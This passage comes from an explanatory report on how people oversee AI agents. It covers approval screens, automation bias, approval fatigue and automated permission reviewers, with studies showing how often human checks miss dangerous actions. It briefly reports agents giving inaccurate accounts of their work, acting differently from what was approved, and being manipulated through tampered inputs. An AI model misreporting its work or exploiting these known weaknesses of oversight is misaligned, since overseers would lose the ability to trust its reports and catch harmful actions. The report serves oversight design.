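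If a monitor can establish that an action breaks a restriction, software can block the action without asking anyone. The researchers tried this with two small open models. The monitor reduced the runs in which an agent carried out an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. It reduced unauthorised actions more than any of the approval screens did, though the tests are not directly comparable. The number of harmless tasks completed fell by four out of 120 with each model. The researchers suggest sending people the cases that the monitor classifies as unknown, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

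Users of commercial agents had few such aids in mid-2026. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. Some proposals label data as private or public and control where it can go. The commercial products tended to rely either on frequent prompts or on automated reviewers that gave users little insight or control. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates.

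### Displays that raise confidence more than accuracy

Some displays make people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of steps that a web-browsing agent shows its user. The new display added a checklist of the task's requirements, each marked with a tick, question mark or cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to highlighted evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used the original and new displays to check the agent's finished answers, half of which were wrong.

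Participants spotted wrong answers faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. These are rough estimates because there were so few participants, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

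The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. In an earlier part of the research, a participant ordering a pizza and side dishes read in the agent's log that three items were in the cart, and believed it. The participant could have seen in the browser that there were only two, but the log was easier to read.

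Participants also approved wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. In a test of three summary formats, they identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Still, a sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each one correctly. In six attempts to compare ticket prices for an aquarium, for instance, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and made up an estimate. Participants noticed in three of them.

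A passed test can reassure people in the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to build small features with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

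In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did some checking beyond the required test, but often the checks could not reveal the fault. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge exposed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant.

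What an approver can see therefore depends partly on what they know. The seven participants who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, although these groups are small. A screen could help by listing the requirements that the checks did not test, as the researchers suggest. In the billing example, it would show "refunds: not tested" beside the green ticks.

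### Warnings about an agent that misleads its user

An attacker who controls what an agent reads can also influence what the agent tells its user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how often people notice this. They recruited 303 participants online and gave each three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering e-mail. The researchers had tampered with the material or tools the agents relied on. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

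Among participants who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6 per cent said yes or were unsure. The figure was 20 per cent with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Fewer could say what was wrong, from 2.7 per cent with the notice to 17.2 per cent with the alert. These rates measure whether participants noticed a problem, so they are not catch rates. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes (101, 103 and 99 in one place, 183, 60 and 60 in another), so the differences between warnings are less certain than the low rates overall.

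The alert helped most when participants could easily check the output. In a web search task, the share who noticed something wrong rose from about 10 to 50 per cent. In tasks that required detailed checks of travel options or e-mails, it rose only from 8 or 9 per cent to 15. Participants who had seen reminders or alerts but noticed nothing wrong often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some said the warnings made the system seem safer. A warning can therefore increase people's trust in a compromised agent if it gives them no practical way to check the problem.

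### What the screen has to contain

An approver needs four things on the screen, which correspond closely to the design principles of Hossain and colleagues.

| On the screen | Invoice example | Subscription example |
|---|---|---|
| The original restriction | "Summary totals only" | Ask before deleting anything |
| The exact action | Send report.csv to the auditor | Submit the form that closes the backup account |
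| Its combined effect | The auditor receives individual invoice rows | The vendor erases the company's backups |
| Evidence from outside the agent | The recorder's entry for copying the rows | The vendor's cancellation page and last night's upload record |

The approval request should quote the restriction in the user's own words, because an agent that has misunderstood "totals only" would probably paraphrase it wrongly too. The software that will carry out the action must supply its exact details, and the system should ask for approval again if any of them change. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues of approving an action and then seeing the agent do something different. In their survey, 63 per cent doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

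The combined effect is the hardest item to supply and the most useful, because it saves the approver from reconstructing the agent's work. The statement describing it should be short, unlike the 711-line warning that Citigroup's trader clicked through in 2022. It can still be wrong, and nobody has yet tested whether approvers would notice, so each claim in it needs a link to a record that the agent did not write. If part of the record is missing, the screen should show this clearly, since an approver may otherwise take "no problem found" to mean that the software checked everything.

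## Whether the approver judges independently of the machine

Evidence on the screen helps only if the approver uses it to reach their own judgement. Automation bias includes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following the machine's wrong advice. For example, the office manager may read a warning on the vendor's cancellation page that stored files will disappear and still click "approve", because the agent has gone through the whole usage log and presumably had a reason to pick this subscription. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the agent marks two of the fourteen subscriptions "check before cancelling" and the manager looks only at those two, nobody examines the backup service.

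Every approval request is at least an implicit recommendation, because the agent has already chosen the action. The approver therefore starts from the machine's answer and needs a reason to disagree with it.

Automation bias overlaps with complacency and approval fatigue. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Approval fatigue builds up with the number of requests. Automation bias can occur without a second task or a long queue, so a rested approver with a single request can still give in to it. Some people skip the check. Others check but discount what they find, or look at the contradicting evidence without taking it in, and a better screen would do little for these last two failures.

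### Students in a simulated cockpit

The best-known numbers come from a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could give wrong instructions or miss events, but that the gauges and map were always right.

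Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports how students handled 100 events with and without an aid. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events on which it was silent, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. The aided students also followed about 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, even though their instruments showed the correct reading, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

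These students deferred to the aid even though they estimated, on average, that it was right about 82 per cent of the time. The true figure was 94 per cent. A general notice that "the agent can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to make an approver judge independently. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

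The joystick task may have encouraged the aided students to rely on the aid, which would make some of their omissions a case of complacency. But the task alone cannot explain the gap, because the other group also did it and missed almost nothing.

### What training, colleagues and expertise failed to fix

Skitka's group then tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The researchers told one third that they could verify the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another third that they must. The last third also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

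Neither the prompt nor the second crew member made a measurable difference. Students with the usual training obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had to verify obeyed 3.31, but that difference could be due to chance. Only explaining the errors clearly helped, and students who received the explanation still obeyed 2.59, or 43 per cent. No remedy reduced the number of events students missed when the aid was silent.

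The result for pairs matters to any organisation that relies on a second approver, as Amazon did when it made peer review mandatory after the Kiro outage. A second approver who sees the same recommendation may make the same mistake, or assume that the first has checked. The experiment gives no support for treating two approvals as twice the protection. But the co-pilots were students working through a set of multiplication problems, so the results don't show that a second person never helps.

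Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation that Aviation Today describes. The warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

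Parasuraman and Manzey reached similar conclusions from their review of the experiments. They found that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Explicit training did, however, reduce one of the two errors in Skitka's experiment.

Expertise can reduce the machine's influence on an approver without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures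 were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. An organisation that appoints its most senior people as approvers can expect them to catch more errors, but even the very experienced radiologists in this study got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

### Physicians with a fallible chatbot

Most of those experiments used aids that gave short alerts or ratings. A language model can also produce fluent arguments for its answer, and recent medical trials have tested how well doctors resist them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half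 of the physicians and inserted errors in three of the six for the other half.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three of the six cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Approval fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference, because there were only six cases.

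The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference could reflect harm from flawed advice, the lost benefit of good advice, or both. A simulation study of 223 health professionals separates these effects. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made a correct decision much more likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved unaided.

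Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, in which the doctor gets the facts ready-made and has no patient to question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by giving physicians spoken suggestions during a consultation, and it also reports a sign of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no such sign. It compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors had evidently not copied the machine's assessments, but they may have paid little attention to the chatbot, so the trial does not show whether they would have caught a bad assessment.

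### People who reject good advice

People can also make too little use of a machine's advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of their 50 physicians access to a language model alongside the usual reference materials. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of the physicians with access may have distrusted the model's answers, while others may not have known how to get good answers from it.

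Psychologists call reluctance to take a machine's advice "algorithm aversion." Medical Economics reports that roughly three quarters of studies on the topic find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. A large experiment on human oversight suggests that this reluctance does not make an approver safe.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional's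 pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The remaining third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

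The professionals followed the two models equally, but not very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Yet the generic model still changed their choices. Without AI, the professionals discriminated against men. With the fair model that bias disappeared, but with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians.

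The professionals' frequent disagreement with the model gave so little protection because it had little to do with the model's flaw. Their own preferences for certain applicants influenced their choices by the same amount in all three groups. They overrode the model to suit their own judgement or taste, which left its bias largely uncorrected. A reviewer can therefore refuse often and still be close to a rubber stamp, if they reject good and bad recommendations alike.

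The experiment is a harsh test in one respect, because it paid people for picking high performers and offered nothing for fairness. Most of them would have earned more by following either model completely, so a professional who followed the generic model may have been pursuing the goal the researchers set. The interviews suggest that professionals face the same pressure in their jobs, since participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) conclude in a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, that testing the model for bias is not enough and that organisations should monitor the decisions people and AI reach together.

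### Programmers and checks that pass

When a coding agent's work passes every automated check, nothing prompts the programmer to look further, just as nothing prompts a pilot when a cockpit aid gives no alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers in this situation missed most of the hidden defects, usually with high confidence. One said that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct".

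Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one had a defect that the supplied checks missed, and one visibly failed the checks. The researchers could then examine who caught the hidden defects and when.

Advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden defects than beginners did, but the researchers detected no difference in thoroughness between people who often delegated long tasks to AI agents and those who rarely did. A company choosing reviewers should therefore look for people who could do the task themselves, rather than people who have used agents a lot. Such people will be harder to find if reviewers' skills fade as agents take over the work.

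Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed the hidden defect. In the first round, they rated their confidence at 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness differed more, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. But these ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks, because some people rate themselves highly whatever they do. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed, although part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably show who was checking effectively.

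A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task with failing checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50 per cent). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9 per cent). If this holds up, a single success is enough to restore an approver's trust in an agent that has just failed. But the second group contained only six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. Participants caught about the same share of hidden defects before a visible failure as after one (39 and 40 per cent), though half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, when everyone had already seen a failure in the first.

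More encouragingly, the share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent between the rounds, after the researchers showed participants how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed. Participants were no more likely than before to do extra checking, but they recognised far more of the defects. One said that failing a task they had thought was correct made them suspect "a trap" in the later ones. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since the study had no comparison group that went without the results. Still, approvers rarely learn how the actions they approved turned out, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained about this lack of feedback.

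### When following the machine is sensible

Relying on a machine can improve the overall result even when it causes some errors. In the cockpit experiment, the students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.7. The aid led students to respond incorrectly to several of the events it got wrong, but they did much better than the students without it on the 88 it got right. Anyone who looked only at the errors would have removed an aid that helped overall. But if missing one of those events had meant a crash, five more correct responses to routine gauges would not have made up for it.

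Whether to check a particular action depends on what the check costs and what it could save. Checking is worthwhile when:

**chance the machine is wrong × chance a check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check**

Suppose the subscription agent is wrong about one cancellation in a hundred, and checking the vendor's page reveals half of its mistakes. If losing the backups would cost the company £100,000, the check is worth £500 on average (0.01 × 0.5 × £100,000). If wrongly cancelling a design tool would cost £40 to put right, the check is worth 20 pence. An agent's good record is therefore a reason to check less only where a mistake would cost little. The manager should check before approving the backup cancellation but can sensibly approve the design tool cancellation without looking, even though the agent is equally reliable in both cases.

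This calculation shows when to check, but not whether an approver who agrees with the machine has exercised any judgement. Comparing how often approvers follow the machine when it is right and when it is wrong helps to show this. An approver who follows 95 per cent of correct recommendations and 90 per cent of wrong ones is deferring almost blindly. If they followed only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, they would still be relying heavily on the machine, but with good judgement.

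Even the 90 per cent figure doesn't prove automation bias, because the approver might have made the same mistakes alone. Researchers can check this by having some people judge the same cases without the machine, as Skitka's group did, or by asking approvers for a provisional answer before they see the recommendation. The machine misled any approvers who dropped a right answer for its wrong one, and those who kept a wrong answer despite correct advice relied on it too little.

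Answering first may also improve the decision. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view (anchoring). The office manager could list the services the company cannot do without before opening the agent's list of fourteen. If the backups were on the manager's list, the conflict with the agent's list would be obvious. This takes time, so it makes sense mainly for decisions that are worth checking according to the calculation above.

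### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, law enforcement and health care, but normally not an agent that cancels software subscriptions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system.

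The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

A provider can meet most of the list through design, because most of it concerns what the system must make possible, but awareness of automation bias is different. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible, and Qazi's physicians had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to question its output. Both groups still followed wrong advice. Explaining the bias reduced one type of error in the cockpit, so the requirement has some value, but awareness alone leaves much of the problem in place.

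Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and compared them with evidence on how well people oversee algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can do harm. Because they are written as if oversight works, he argues, they make it acceptable to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too flawed or controversial to use. Agencies and vendors gain a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong they can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

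The first claim is too strong if it means oversight always fails. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from their autonomous cars in time. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Because results vary between settings, a law cannot assume that a given overseer will succeed, which is all that Green's second claim requires.

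Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both the justification and the evidence. The Parliament Magazine's article makes the narrower proposal that the Act should require tests of human oversight. Either rule would have exposed the problem in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where the overseers had full power to override the generic model and knew about its flaw, but did not prevent the discrimination.

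## Whether attention survives the number of requests

An approver may review the first request of the day carefully and approve the fiftieth with barely a look. This decline in scrutiny, called approval fatigue, occurs when approvers receive many requests and most are harmless. It lowers the catch rate over time, so a checkpoint that works in a short trial with a fresh reviewer can fail in ordinary use.

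### How approval fatigue develops

Agents ask for permission often. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in manual mode, Claude Code stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Zhong and colleagues note that a single session can bring hundreds of prompts.

If the subscription agent asked the office manager before every sign-in, page and download, the manager would get eight requests for each of 14 subscriptions, or 112 in total, and one of them would erase the backups. At 20 seconds each, reading them all properly would take 37 minutes, while clicking "approve" at two seconds each would take less than four. Nearly all of the reading would turn up nothing. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

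After a few dozen harmless requests, the manager starts to skim. Skimming has saved half an hour and seems to do no harm, because nobody notices missing backups until they need them, so the manager keeps doing it. By the eightieth request, the manager is approving out of habit, even when a request differs from the others by one word.

People respond less to anything they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. They also learn from 79 harmless requests that the next one is probably harmless. Neither effect is tiredness, although the word "fatigue" suggests it. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it does little to change what the reviewer has learned to expect.

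### Earlier evidence from warnings and alarms

Habituation can start quickly. *The approval prompt nobody reads* (2026), an article on the software blog tianpan.co, reports that in brain scans, the response of visual areas to a repeated warning drops measurably after the second viewing. Tiredness is unlikely to explain such an early drop.

Hospitals show how hard it can be to stay attentive when most alarms are false. The same article reports that one children's hospital counted 5,300 alarms in one day, 95 per cent of them false. Staff therefore had to find about 265 real alarms among some 5,000 false ones. Patients have died when nobody responded to a sounding monitor. The hospital's count does not show how many real alarms its staff missed.

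A 2013 field study found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2 per cent of warnings about a site's security certificate, according to another tianpan.co article (2026). Like an approval rate, this figure does not separate mistakes from sensible decisions, because a harmless error in a website's setup can trigger the same warning as an attack.

A nurse can ignore an alarm, but a user has to answer an approval request to make it go away, and "approve" is the answer that lets the work continue.

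### One dangerous command in a coding session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how often people catch a dangerous request from a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

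Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 11.6 to 15.8 per cent, so a larger sample of similar people would probably have given a similar result. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how the two compared on each command:

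| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Those the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the software alone.

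The fall in refusals from 17 to 5 per cent looks like fatigue, but it accounts for few of the missed commands. If the refusal rate had stayed at 17 per cent, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved. Even early in the session, before many prompts had arrived, most testers approved the command. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other work, and others may not have understood the command or may have trusted the agent.

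### How far the tester study can be trusted

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 per cent of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Testers who approved a destructive command on a machine set up for the study may have judged, correctly, that it could do little damage. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6 per cent is best read as a catch rate for people with little at stake, and engineers working on their own production systems might do considerably better.

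Anthropic's interest in promoting its automated reviewer may have affected the study's choice of comparison, though it is no reason to doubt the counts. The study compared the software with people who were mostly approving requests without careful review. Anthropic had conceded in March that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

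The announcement doesn't say how often testers refused harmless prompts, so it is hard to tell how well they distinguished them from dangerous ones. Ordinary Claude Code users reject about 3 per cent of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. They would then have been paying some attention to danger early on, but approving almost everything later. This comparison is rough because the 3 per cent comes from different people doing different work.

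The decline may reflect which testers reach 50 prompts rather than fatigue. Testers who approve without reading get through more prompts in the same time, so they are more likely to reach 50. Suppose half of the testers read every prompt and refuse 29 per cent of dangerous commands, while the other half click through without reading and refuse 5 per cent. Early in the session, the average refusal rate is 17 per cent. If only the second half get past 50 prompts, the rate then falls to 5 per cent, although nobody's attention has changed.

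Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command or how many testers encountered it late. If only 100 testers had encountered it after 50 prompts, the confidence interval around 5 per cent would run from about 2 to 11 per cent. A better design would place the command at random and, among testers who went past 50 prompts, compare those who encountered it early with those who encountered it late. Both groups would then contain the same mix of people who read the prompts and people who click through them.

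Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted the main conclusion. He wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that the automated reviewer is a better solution than constant questions, but noted that it still let 11 per cent of the commands through. He asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden malicious instructions, but not of the tester study. Nobody appears to have replicated that study directly.

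### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

The closest independent data come from a browser game, described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and lose points for approving threats or blocking safe commands. The developer analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs and found that the average player caught about 66 per cent of the threats, almost five times the testers' rate.

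The game warned players about threats, kept score, and made about a third of the commands dangerous, whereas each tester in the study got only one dangerous command among dozens of prompts. These differences should raise the game's catch rate, because people who expect threats look for them. The gap is therefore a reason not to use a catch rate from a security exercise, where threats are frequent, to estimate the rate in ordinary work.

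The players succeeded partly by refusing many commands. About 35 per cent caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Seven per cent approved everything. Players blocked a routine command to clear old build files 45 per cent of the time. A user this suspicious at work would often interrupt the agent and might soon stop checking.

Players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more towards the end of a run. The developer suggests fatigue or the stress of the clock running out may be responsible. The clock seems the better explanation, since misses rose at the end of both short and long runs. If the number of requests were the cause, misses should have begun to rise after a similar number of commands in each.

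### Why users approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. The figure in the August announcement was 97 per cent, which means that rejections fell by more than half, from 7 to 3 per cent. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have improved, or the more cautious users may have moved to other settings. Anthropic does not break the figures down enough to distinguish these explanations.

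The same users reject plans much more often than commands, turning down 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic uses the contrast to suggest that people scrutinise plans but click through commands by reflex. Fatigue would explain this, since plans are rarer than commands and more obviously need thought. The contrast shows that users are willing to say no to the agent, but not that they examine plans thirteen times as carefully, because there are other good reasons to reject a plan more often.

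Plans may simply be wrong more often than commands, because a plan commits the agent to one interpretation of the task, while most commands are small steps towards something the user has already accepted. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan but rarely in a single command.

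Many rejections probably reflect taste. A developer who rejects a sound plan because they prefer a different software library has improved the result by their own standards, but has not caught anything harmful. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive, because the agent has not started the work, while refusing a command interrupts a half-finished task.

Plans are also easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and displays of file changes give approvers the most information, while most prompts in commercial products show a raw one-line command. People who ask for a plan have presumably already decided to read it.

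Fatigue probably explains some of the gap, since few testers refused a clearly dangerous command. But 39 per cent is a rejection rate, which doesn't show how many harmful plans users catch. Measuring that would require showing users harmful plans, as the tester study did with commands.

### Attention over months

Users also report that their attention fades over longer periods. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34 per cent said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 21 per cent approved by default. One interviewee was concerned at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". People still pay some attention where they expect danger, since 77 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. This closer checking helps only if the dangerous request looks like one of these.

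Developers who are careful in general still seem to approve some actions without close review. Wu and colleagues found that 64 per cent of developers often approve at least one of seven kinds of action this way. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved without close review more often than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The figures are self-reported, and carelessness is easy to underreport.

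Records of code review avoid that problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Reviewers left an average of 1.01 comments on specific lines of code in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth, a fall of 22 per cent. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers did not simply become more lenient with everyone.

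Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rising approval rates better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong approves the change and has little to comment on. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They acknowledge that if the agents improved, the rising approvals would be rational.

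### A model of a reviewer who tires

If attention runs out, asking about more actions can let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, works out when this would happen. Its model uses 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which its author had labelled as needing approval or a block. Software scores each action for risk, then either runs it or escalates it, meaning that it sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability *r* depends on the number of requests so far, *ℓ*, and on a capacity *C*:

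*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 50 per cent at the 50th and staying at 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. It averages about 65 per cent over the first 80 requests and just under 50 per cent over all 125.

| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if all are escalated |
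|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64 per cent of the actions lets 42 per cent of the danger through. Escalating everything lets 57 per cent through, even though the reviewer then sees every dangerous action. This happens because the extra harmless requests arrive among the dangerous ones and tire the reviewer, so more of the dangerous ones come when the reviewer is less attentive. If the extra requests all came at the end of the queue, they could only reduce the danger that gets through, because even an exhausted reviewer in the model stops one dangerous action in five.

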